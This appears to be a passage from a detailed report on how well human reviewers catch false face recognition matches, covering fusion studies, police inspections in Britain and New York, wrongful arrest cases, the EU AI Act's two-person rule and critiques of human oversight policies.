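Averaging the ratings of three unselected students raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.941. With three selected students it reached 0.963, so an agency can benefit from both selecting reviewers and averaging their ratings. The gains from averaging levelled off at about eight people, as in the crowd studies. Using three reviewers per list triples the staff time, while a selection test takes little time after the first day.

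Some teams of three did consistently better than their members' individual scores predicted. This advantage disappeared when Balsdon and colleagues measured accuracy by d′, which measures how well people distinguish matches from non-matches, separately from any tendency to favor one answer. The data therefore did not support the popular explanation that people on good teams look at faces in different ways and so make different errors. The researchers suggest instead that averaging corrects extreme habits in how people use the scale, as when one member says "match" too readily and another too rarely.

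### Examiners with colleagues and with algorithms

In the 2018 comparison test of 20 difficult pairs, Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of up to ten people from each group. With four forensic facial examiners, the median AUC was 1.0, meaning that at least half of the randomly selected groups separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs perfectly. Groups of three super-recognizers also had a median of 1.0. The average of two facial reviewers or seven fingerprint examiners was as accurate as one typical facial examiner. Ten untrained students together reached only 0.88, below the typical facial examiner's 0.93.

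The perfect medians should be read with caution because the test had only 20 pairs. A group that made no errors on 20 pairs might still make some on a few hundred. The test also had only 13 super-recognizers, so many of the random groups shared members.

The researchers also averaged each examiner's ratings with the scores of four algorithms:

| Second judgment averaged with one examiner's ratings | AUC of the algorithm alone | Result |
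|---|---|---|
| Best 2017 algorithm | 0.96 | Better than two examiners |
| Other 2017 algorithm | 0.85 | About the same as two examiners |
| 2016 algorithm | 0.76 | About the same as two examiners |
| 2015 algorithm | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |

When an examiner's judgments were combined with the best algorithm's, the median AUC was 1.0, and adding the other 2017 algorithm did not improve it. The 2016 algorithm helped about as much as a second examiner did, even though it was much less accurate than a typical examiner. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses, so their errors overlap less than those of two people.

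Averaging also reduced confident errors. An examiner combined with the best algorithm made fewer of them than two examiners combined. Some of the reduction is probably automatic, since two ratings average +3 only if both are +3.

### The proximal accuracy rule

These results are for typical examiners, but an agency has to decide about particular people. In the 2025 paper, Phillips and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a given person would help. They reused the 30-second ratings of upright faces from the 2015 study at the FBI academy, in which 73 people rated each pair from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people).

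The algorithm was a neural network published in 2015. For each pair, it produced a distance between the two faces' vectors, with a larger distance meaning less alike. Before averaging, the researchers had to put these distances on the human scale:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) ÷ (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the distance for the pair, s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest distances in the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If distances ran from 20 to 100, a distance of 40 would become (20 ÷ 80) × 4 + 1 = 2. Averaging that with a reviewer's rating of 4 would give 3.

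An agency judges cases as they arrive, so it would have to fix the smallest and largest distances in advance. Even when the ranges are equal, a cautious examiner who mostly uses the middle of the scale has less influence on the average than an algorithm whose scores spread across all of it.

Phillips and colleagues then calculated the fusion benefit for every possible pair of people and for every person with the algorithm:

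fusion benefit = AUC of the average − AUC of the better of the two

A positive benefit means that averaging two judgments was more accurate than relying on the better judge alone. The benefit fell as the gap between the two judges' accuracy grew, with a correlation of −0.74 for pairs of people and −0.90 for people with the algorithm. Under what the researchers call the proximal accuracy rule, two judgments should be combined only when the judges are similarly accurate. Earlier studies had found the same pattern for doctors who diagnosed cancer from mammograms and skin lesions.

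The algorithm is the better judge in every pairing with a person who scored below it, so the correlation of −0.90 mostly shows that averages are more accurate when the person is more accurate. The more useful result is that, on this test, a person could score up to 0.092 AUC below the algorithm and still improve on it when their judgments were combined. The algorithm scored 0.947, so even someone who scored 0.855 alone could help.

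The bell-curve model shows why such a limit exists. If two judges use the scale equally widely and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

d′ of the average = (d′ of the first + d′ of the second) ÷ √(2 × (1 + r))

If two judges' errors are unrelated, averaging their ratings beats the better judge alone only when the weaker judge's d′ is at least 41% of the better judge's. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the threshold rises to 61%. Below the threshold, the weaker judge's rating adds more error than information. The observed limit of 0.855 corresponds to about 65% of the algorithm's d′, which is close to what the model predicts when people and software share some of their errors.

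### Leaving out the people who do not help

Phillips and colleagues turned the rule into a procedure they call intelligent fusion, or selective fusion. If a person's AUC is within the limit, the computer averages that person's ratings with the algorithm's scores. Otherwise it uses the algorithm's scores alone. They compared this procedure with averaging every person's ratings with the algorithm's scores, and with pairing people only with each other. They then repeated the analysis on the 2018 test, using the best algorithm from that test.

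| Average AUC | 2015 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People paired for the best overall result | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Limit used for selective fusion | 0.092 | 0.188 |

On the 2015 test, selective fusion scored only 0.007 higher on average than combining everyone's judgments with the algorithm's, but the difference was larger for the weakest reviewers. When everyone was included, about a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. The worst score under selective fusion was 0.947, because the algorithm replaced anyone outside the limit.

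The 2018 test provides stronger evidence for selecting reviewers. It included many more people without face training, and averaging all their ratings with the algorithm's gave a lower mean AUC than the algorithm alone. An agency could therefore make its system less accurate by requiring a human rating in every case and averaging it in regardless of who gives it.

Optimal human pairs did about as well as selective fusion on the 2015 test and significantly worse on the 2018 test. A computer chose these pairs by searching for the division into pairs with the highest average AUC, using the same answers the researchers then used to score them. A real office would have to pair its staff before knowing how they would do on new cases, so its results would probably lie between those for random and optimal pairs.

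### Better algorithms and unmeasured staff

The selective fusion results are also optimistic because Phillips and colleagues chose the limit that gave the highest average AUC and then reported the AUC at that limit for the same people and pairs of faces. A fairer test would set the limit on one set of faces and apply it to another. The best limit on the 2018 test was twice as large, so an agency cannot simply adopt 0.092.

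A limit also does not stay valid when the algorithm improves. Current algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. If an algorithm has an AUC of 0.999, adding a person's judgment can raise it by at most 0.001. By the formula above, the person would need an AUC of about 0.90 to improve on that algorithm if their errors were unrelated to its errors, and about 0.98 if they shared errors to the extent implied by the 2015 test. An untrained reviewer with a d′ of 1.70 has an AUC of about 0.89 and would make the combination worse than the algorithm alone, but a strong examiner might still help.

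Combining the judgments of people and software can help more where the software makes more errors, but only if people are nearly as accurate as the software. They may not be, even when the images are poor. In the low-resolution experiment by Merino and colleagues, the algorithm was far more accurate than untrained people until the image became so small that both failed.

Few agencies know their reviewers' accuracy well enough to apply the rule, and even a dedicated test may be too short to measure it. On the 20 pairs of the 2018 test, one badly misjudged non-mated pair could lower a person's AUC by 0.125, more than the entire limit from the 2015 test. The agency must also measure the algorithm's accuracy on similar photographs. The 2015 network scored 0.947 on one test but only 0.68 on the other, apparently in the same published version. The same reviewer could therefore be too inaccurate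 to help the network with one set of photographs and much more accurate than it with another.

Everyone near the top of a candidate list has a high score, including the strangers, so that score does less to separate true matches from false ones. The fusion studies used pairs that researchers had chosen in advance, and the passport team study averaged only people's ratings. None of them tested whether averaging a reviewer's rating with the search software's own score catches more of that software's false matches.

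Averaging also changes the reviewer's role. Most reviewers see the software's result and then make the decision, and participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiments overruled many correct results when they did this. Averaging avoids this problem because reviewers rate the faces independently and a formula combines the answers. But a reviewer who is certain that the software is wrong can only pull the average towards the middle. If the rescaled score is 1.2 and an examiner answers 5, the result is 3.1, and the agency's threshold determines whether that counts as a match. Under selective fusion, the software alone decides the cases of the least accurate reviewers.

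An agency could let reviewers stop a case when they see an obvious sign of a wrong match, such as a scar that only one of the two people has. It would then have to check how often they stop correct matches, because a veto lets a reviewer's mistake decide the outcome, which averaging was meant to prevent.

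## What inspections and wrongful arrests show about police review

Police procedures in Britain and New York rely on successive checks rather than averaged ratings. One person compares the probe with the candidates, another reviews or approves the result, and investigators are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. In November 2026, official inspectors in both places reported that officers had sometimes skipped one of these checks or kept no record of it. Several wrongful arrests also suggest that a second check can repeat the first comparison without adding new information, a problem that better record-keeping would not solve.

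### British investigators who took matches for evidence

The British report came from His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales. It covers retrospective searches, in which police compare a face from existing footage or photographs with stored images, mostly custody photographs. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

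The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says the investigating officer should check any match that a trained operator has confirmed and consider the other evidence. HMICFRS reported in a press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, that some less experienced investigators did not understand they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. Some did not know that the police treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and not as evidence.

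Other investigators acted on matches without making enough enquiries. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, reports that officers "relied too heavily" on a match and took inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Ignorance of the rule is probably easier to fix than this overreliance. Training courses have done little to make people better at matching faces, but they can teach officers the legal status of a match. They may do less for an officer who knows the rule but finds the likeness so convincing that further enquiries seem a formality.

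The campaign group Big Brother Watch responded that officers were treating face recognition "as bona fide evidence rather than a probability score". The inspectors' finding was narrower, covering only some investigators and a small number of cases. The group was also wrong to call the similarity score a probability, a mistake an investigator could easily make. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person.

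The inspectors also examined a decision about the threshold that affected how many false matches reviewers had to catch. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the Police National Database's algorithm, at the threshold then in use, returned more false positives for some demographic groups. The police raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. They then lowered it in November 2024 after feedback from forces, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

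Liberty, a civil liberties group, alleges on its campaign page *Facial Recognition* that some forces lobbied to keep a system they knew was biased because the more accurate version produced fewer matches. The sequence of events fits that allegation but does not show what the forces knew or intended. Whatever their motive, the lower threshold gave reviewers more wrong matches to reject. HMICFRS could not say for certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

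### What database users knew and what forces audited

Alongside the inspection report, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, about 13% of those eligible. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure.

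Someone who is unsure may ask a colleague, so fewer than a third may have believed that a match was enough. Respondents may also differ from the 87% who did not answer. Still, the respondents were users of the database, and Biometric Update reports that most of the existing guidance and training is for its operators. Investigators who only receive the results have had less opportunity to learn the rule. Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches, so many requests come from the people least likely to understand the results.

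Forces have to audit 1% of their search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which LBC reports, show how the 43 forces in England and Wales had done:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

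Ten forces missed the requirement by auditing too many records, which is harmless. The other 31 that missed it could not show that they had done the audit, although some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done part of it.

Even if carried out in full, the required audit would be a weak check on a small force. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, so they needed to examine at most ten records each. If one search in 20 had a serious fault, a random sample of ten would include a faulty search only about 40% of the time. At the same rate, a force with 25,000 searches would examine 250 and almost certainly find faulty ones. An auditor who reads only the paperwork can also miss a wrong match, because a reviewer who confused two men may still have filled in the form correctly.

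The audits found that some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable results less likely. Reviewers can do little to make such a search more reliable.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, separately audited London's Metropolitan Police. It rated the force "reasonable" overall but made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Staff said they searched the national database only when the force's own system found no match. This saves work, but a person the first search did not find is probably less likely than the average suspect to be in the national database, so reviewers of the second search should expect more candidate lists that do not include the person sought.

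### Missing approvals in New York

The Office of the Inspector General for the New York Police Department (NYPD), part of the city's Department of Investigation, released its report on 17 November. The report focused on the people who run searches, whereas the British findings mostly concern the investigators who receive the results. NYPD policy requires a colleague to review each candidate match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to investigators.

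Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that about 33% of the NYPD Intelligence Division's searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review. This does not prove that a third of the searches broke the rules, because the inspector general considered the written requirement ambiguous. The figure may also include searches that produced no candidate for a supervisor to approve. It does not cover the roughly 26,000 analyses that the department's Facial Identification Section, a separate unit, carried out in 2025.

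Authorized units also failed to document peer reviews, so the inspector general could not easily tell whether a colleague had compared the faces carefully or nobody had looked. The NYPD says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one support center and requests into a central case system. That should make missing reviews easier to notice, but a completed entry will show only that somebody approved a match.

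A supervisor who does compare the faces acts as a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of the software's false matches, close to the rate for untrained people on the hardest pairs in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. If the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, only 4% of false matches would get past both. But suppose reviewers always reject half of the false matches, and the other half are such close lookalikes that each reviewer accepts 40% of them. Each reviewer still accepts 20% overall, but 8% of false matches now get past both, twice as many. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already approved the match may catch even fewer.

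Reviewers also need to see the original probe. The NYPD's products include a paintbrush and other editing tools that go beyond what its policy allows. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively, but said current staff do not. If someone has repainted part of a face, a reviewer working from the edited picture may be comparing the candidate with the editor's guess at how that part looked. A 2025 city law requires the police to keep both the original and edited images. Liberty alleges that some British forces have searched with "photofit" images, which resemble police sketches, so reviewers of those searches would have no photograph of the suspect to check.

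The investigation followed a complaint by the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers defend people in New York's criminal courts. The society alleged that NYPD staff had used other agencies to evade limits on searching beyond the department's own photographs. In one case, an investigator asked a fire department official to search for a demonstrator using Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. A judge found that this clearly broke police policy.

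The inspector general found 98 approved requests to U.S. Customs and Border Protection in police logs, with no refusals and little explanation of the approvals, which had not followed the department's procedure. This suggests that supervisors refused fewer than about 3% of requests, but only if the logs would have included refusals. Otherwise, the count is not evidence of how strict they were.

### Who compared the photographs before an arrest

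Individual cases show more clearly whether a check was missing, went wrong or merely repeated the match. Robert Williams's case in Detroit is the best documented of those described here. An analyst reviewed the candidates and still chose an innocent man, so a rule that only required someone to look at the list would not have protected him.

According to Liberty, police in Britain wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a town he had never visited, after a retrospective search flagged him. Big Brother Watch says the police held him for nine hours. Under the procedure in the government's factsheet, the trained operator and the investigating officer should both have compared the photographs before the arrest. The officer may have done so and repeated the operator's mistake, or may have relied on the operator's answer without comparing the photographs. To tell which happened, an inspector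 would need a separate record from each of them. A statement that "the officers thought he looked like the suspect" would not be enough.

In the case of Angela Lipps, an American woman wrongly arrested after a face recognition match, a detective compared her driving licence and social media photographs with the picture of the suspect. Using several photographs is better than using one, because they show how a stranger's face varies and can expose a match that depends on one unusual picture. In the Detroit case, a careful look at Robert Williams's current licence photograph, which neither search had returned, might have raised doubts. But if a person generally looks like the suspect, more photographs will show the same resemblance. They provide independent evidence only if they reveal something besides the face, such as a tattoo the suspect lacks or proof that the person was elsewhere at the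 time.

Trevis Williams, a different man from the one in Detroit, says such evidence existed in his case. New York police arrested him in April 2025 after using face recognition in a public lewdness investigation. He said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He spent two days in custody on a charge of indecent exposure. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after the defense told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

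If that account is right, the police could have checked the match against the suspect's height, which face recognition software does not measure. A difference of eight inches should have counted heavily against the match, unless the description was unreliable. The mistake would then be that the police did not look for contrary evidence or did not act on it, and a more accurate face reviewer might not have prevented the arrest.

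The account comes from Williams and his lawyer. The inspector general's report includes the Legal Aid Society's letter about the case, but that does not make the letter's claims the inspector general's findings. The society counts seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition over five years. It counts only cases its lawyers have seen, so the figure is not a citywide total and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

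### Lineups built around a lookalike

Police may also show the match to a witness, as they did with a photo lineup in the case of Jalil Richardson. In a photo lineup, the witness sees the suspect's photograph among pictures of other people, called fillers, and says whether any of them is the culprit. Although the witness remembers the crime, the identification is less independent of the software match than it seems, because both are based on the face and the software search has already selected someone who resembles the culprit.

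The value of an identification depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

strength of the identification = P(picks suspect | guilty) ÷ P(picks suspect | innocent)

Suppose witnesses viewing six-person lineups pick the culprit half the time when he is present and pick someone 30% of the time when he is absent. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, witnesses pick him a sixth as often, or 5% of the time. They therefore pick a guilty suspect ten times as often as an innocent one, so picking the suspect makes the odds of his guilt ten times higher.

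The software may instead have found the innocent suspect among millions of photographs because he resembles the culprit, while the fillers match only a general description. If he attracts half of the wrong choices, witnesses pick him 15% of the time, and an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by only 3.3. An identification would then raise a 50% probability of guilt to 77%, compared with 91% in the first lineup. If he looked so much like the culprit that witnesses picked him as often as they would pick the culprit, an identification would not change the odds of guilt.

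These percentages are invented, but lineup experiments by Argueta and colleagues support the direction of the effect. Their participants were also more confident when they wrongly picked lookalikes from larger databases. A detective may therefore trust a match most when the software has found an especially close lookalike, because the witness is then more likely to sound sure.

The lineup adds even less if the witness knows the culprit only from the security video, because the witness is then repeating the reviewer's comparison of the footage with the suspect, but from memory. Someone who saw the crime in person may remember things the camera missed, though portraits give them little chance to use a memory of height, build or voice.

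An innocent suspect would stand out less in a lineup if police chose fillers who resemble the culprit about as closely as he does. Police might find these fillers lower down the candidate list that included the suspect, after making sure that none of them could be the culprit. The lineup would also be harder for a good witness, and the suspect might still be the closest likeness, because a reviewer selected him for his resemblance. Evidence of where the suspect was at the time of the crime avoids this problem, because resembling the culprit does not make him more likely to have been in the same town.

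### The false matches that nobody counted

Wrongful arrests reveal some of reviewers' mistakes, but when a reviewer correctly rejects a lookalike, there is usually no victim, lawsuit or news report. Judging police review fairly would require knowing how many false matches reviewers accept and how many they reject, and the published figures do not provide these numbers.

British police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for a reviewer to judge, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face comparison software and credits these figures to HMICFRS, while Biometric Update gives a total of more than 300,000 searches. To measure the reviewers' contribution, we would also need to know how many of the searches with possible matches returned only the wrong people,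 how often reviewers accepted one of them as a match, and how often investigators later discovered the mistake.

Even if we knew the number of wrongful arrests, we could not calculate what share of false matches reviewers stop. Suppose police arrested ten innocent people, and investigators cleared another 90 whom reviewers had also wrongly accepted as matches. Reviewers would have stopped 99% of the false matches if there had been 10,000 to begin with, but only 50% if there had been 200.

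Forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations, and they generally could not show that the searches had improved performance. HMICFRS wants the National Police Chiefs' Council to set requirements for this data by the end of 2027. Amanda Blakeman, the council's lead for the Police National Database, replied that work was already under way to strengthen training, oversight and performance monitoring.

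Useful records would include every reviewer's decision, including rejections, what the reviewer knew about earlier decisions, and any later evidence that confirmed or contradicted the match. A force would still seldom learn whether a rejected candidate was the offender, because police don't investigate rejected candidates. Test searches with known answers would help show how often reviewers reject the right person.

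## Rules that require human confirmation or outside evidence

Rules can guard against wrong matches by requiring more people to look at the photographs, as the European Union's AI Act does, or by requiring evidence that does not come from the photographs, as some American police rules and a recent court ruling do. The second approach protects better against lookalikes if the evidence is separate from the face comparison.

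### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include biometric identification systems and some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

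The article also requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Some participants in Fysh and Bindemann's research still used the software's labels after being told to disregard them, so an on-screen warning might satisfy the law without changing many decisions. A stop button is useful when a system obviously malfunctions, but a false match with a lookalike appears on the screen like any other match.

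Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for people on a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

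The two-person requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies cannot exempt themselves, and the rest of Article 14 still applies to them. But the exception covers work where a wrong match can most easily lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The article does not define "separately", so an agency could argue that it has complied even if the second reviewer already knows the first one's answer. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. An operator who picked someone from a candidate list could therefore provide one of the two confirmations of that choice.

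The article also does not set a level of accuracy for "competence". An agency could appoint two long-serving employees who have taken a course, although experience and most courses do not make people better at matching strangers' faces. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* caution that human oversight does not solve every problem and depends on the overseer's knowledge, training and authority.

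*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can show that two trained people signed a form, but measuring how many false matches they would catch requires testing them on known false matches.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and the other uses listed with it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guideline on human oversight that covers Article 14 and includes a section on biometric identification.

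### What a second reviewer adds

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer accepts a share p of the software's false matches, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions on those matches. The share that both accept is:

P(both accept) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people accepted 21% of the false matches in the strictest band. If two such reviewers erred independently, both would accept about 4% of these matches (0.21²). If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept about 13% (0.044 + 0.5 × 0.166). If they always made the same mistakes, the second reviewer would catch none of the false matches that the first accepted.

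The same formula gives the share of true matches that the two-person rule would block. The volunteers accepted only 67% of true matches, and a single refusal is enough to block one.

| Correlation between reviewers | False matches both accept | True matches at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 44% |
| 1 (identical) | 21% | 33% |

If true and false matches are equally common, and the correlation is the same for both kinds, the second reviewer blocks about four additional true matches for every three additional false ones. The ratio is worse if the software produces mostly true matches.

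In the 67% figure, "not sure" answers count as rejections because a reviewer who is unsure cannot confirm a match. Fewer true matches would be lost with easier pairs. If each reviewer accepted 92% of true matches, as on the full Glasgow test, two independent reviewers would block 15% of them, and two whose decisions had a correlation of 0.5 would block 12%.

An organisation could also reduce false matches by telling one reviewer to be stricter. Under the bell-curve model, a single reviewer of the volunteers' ability who accepted only 13% of false matches would accept about 54% of true ones. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would accept 56% at the same false acceptance rate, so adding the second reviewer would gain only about two percentage points. The gain is much larger with two independent reviewers, who would accept 45% of true matches at a false acceptance rate of 4%, compared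 with about 32% for a single reviewer at that rate.

The experiments described so far did not measure this correlation for reviewers of software matches, but it is unlikely to be zero. An organisation can lower it by hiding each reviewer's answer from the other. Averaging the two reviewers' ratings would lose fewer true matches than requiring both to confirm, as paragraph 5 does.

### The Osorio ruling

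In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest to continue, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the case in detail.

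In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspected fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence and left after the cashier doubted his driving licence. Kilmer ran a clear still from the bank's cameras through face recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had compared the photograph with the video and that the men matched. He said he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and did not tell the court that he had used face recognition.

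Police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, according to Diario Judicial, though ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024. He was sent to Kentucky and was released on bail after about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May because he could show he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable arrests, forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He compared unquestioning trust in face recognition to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software is probably more reliable. Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which an officer relied on an FBI record without checking it. Meredith replied that this was materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

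The ruling is not a final judgment. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had asked the judge to decide the case on the written claims alone. At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meredith refused and also declined, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violate clearly established rights. Later evidence could change both results.

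The ruling also leaves open whether a careful human comparison would count as corroboration. Kilmer claimed to have compared the pictures, but in the images in the case, Osorio had little in common with the suspect beyond being a Black man with facial hair, and the complaint alleges that Kilmer exercised no independent judgment. The same argument would be harder to make if two conscientious officers had confirmed a close lookalike. The Florence police's own rule was stricter and required additional investigation before a match could establish probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest.

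Osorio's work in Nebraska was useful evidence because it didn't depend on his face. Suppose software returns 100 true and 100 false matches, and a single reviewer accepts 67 of the true ones and 21 of the false ones. If investigators could show that 60% of the innocent people had been elsewhere, about eight false matches would remain and no more true ones would be lost. Requiring two reviewers to accept each match instead, with a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions, would leave 13 false matches and only 56 true ones. The 60% is invented, but the check would work just as well on close lookalikes.

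Police sometimes find no positive evidence of guilt even when they have the right person. Under a rule that requires such evidence, they would then have to keep investigating or drop the case.

### Evidence that depends on the match

Detroit changed its rules after the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, and its 2024 settlement with Williams led to further changes. Police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a photo lineup generated from one, according to White's Associated Press report, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

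Woodruff's arrest followed a lineup of that kind. Police put her photograph in it after a face recognition search, and a carjacking victim picked her. Officers arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. In August 2025 a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. A lineup identification can therefore satisfy a court even when it adds little to the software match.

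Police in Florida obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon based on a possible face recognition match and a restaurant employee picking him from a lineup, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). The database had flagged him as a "93% match" for a man accused of trying to lure a child from the restaurant. Dillon's lawyers say the police ignored other evidence. An employee had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away, and a search of licence plate cameras had not found his car near the scene. Dillon had also told an officer that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and his lawsuit is pending.

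If those allegations are true, the case would have satisfied a rule that requires only one more piece of evidence. A better rule would also require investigators to look for evidence against the match and report it when they apply for a warrant.

Even strong contrary evidence doesn't help if an officer explains it away. A casino's system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man banned from the premises, but Killinger had an official driving licence in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that an employee of the state licensing office might have helped him get it, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. In a brief supporting Killinger's lawsuit, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project argue that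 human review adds a risk of error and that corroboration was "wholly absent".

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies still give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When one of these algorithms causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the operator. His examples include Detroit.

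The Kentucky case shows how blame can fall on one person. The police department had a written rule that matches were only leads, and Osorio is suing the detective. Yet Kilmer would deserve blame for misleading a court however good the software was. An agency can also be at fault when an operator is, and Killinger's lawyers argue that the city of Reno is liable for training its officers inadequately.

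Even in the strictest band, the untrained volunteers caught 79% of false matches, so Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong for clear photographs. Edakoth and colleagues see this result as support for human review, though reviewers who see the software's answer may catch fewer false matches. Police searches that return a fixed number of candidates also need somebody to reject the wrong ones. Green could reply that this is a reason to limit such searches rather than to trust the reviewer.

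Detroit's experience suggests that strict rules don't always encourage use. Detroit police made 100 face recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of the nine produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Lawsuits and bad publicity may explain part of the fall. Detroit also requires outside evidence, so its figures are weak evidence about policies that require only a human check.

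Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. For face recognition, an agency could produce this evidence by testing its own reviewers on false matches from its own software. It would need to repeat the test after a major upgrade, because reviewers' accuracy varies with the algorithm and the threshold. Testing would cost more than requiring a second signature, but it would show whether reviewers catch false matches.

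### Other AI systems

The two-reviewer formula applies to any yes-or-no check, such as judging a medical scan or a loan application. Two people who rely on the same misleading information will tend to make the same mistake. Rare errors are also easy to miss outside face matching, as in mammography, and fingerprint examiners can be influenced by what they already know about a case. Workload matters in other fields too. Green noted that the people overseeing Gmail's spam-protection algorithm have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

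The percentages for face matching do not apply to other kinds of review. The 21% comes from untrained people looking at particular pairs of faces, and reviewers of medical scans or loan applications could do much better or worse. Super-recognizers' talent and the other-race effect are also entirely or largely specific to faces.

Organisations may be more complacent about checking face matches than other biometric matches. Edakoth and colleagues point out that reviewers of fingerprint and iris matches have needed special training because people have no natural ability to compare fingerprints or irises. People recognise faces naturally, so employers more readily assume that anyone can check a face match.

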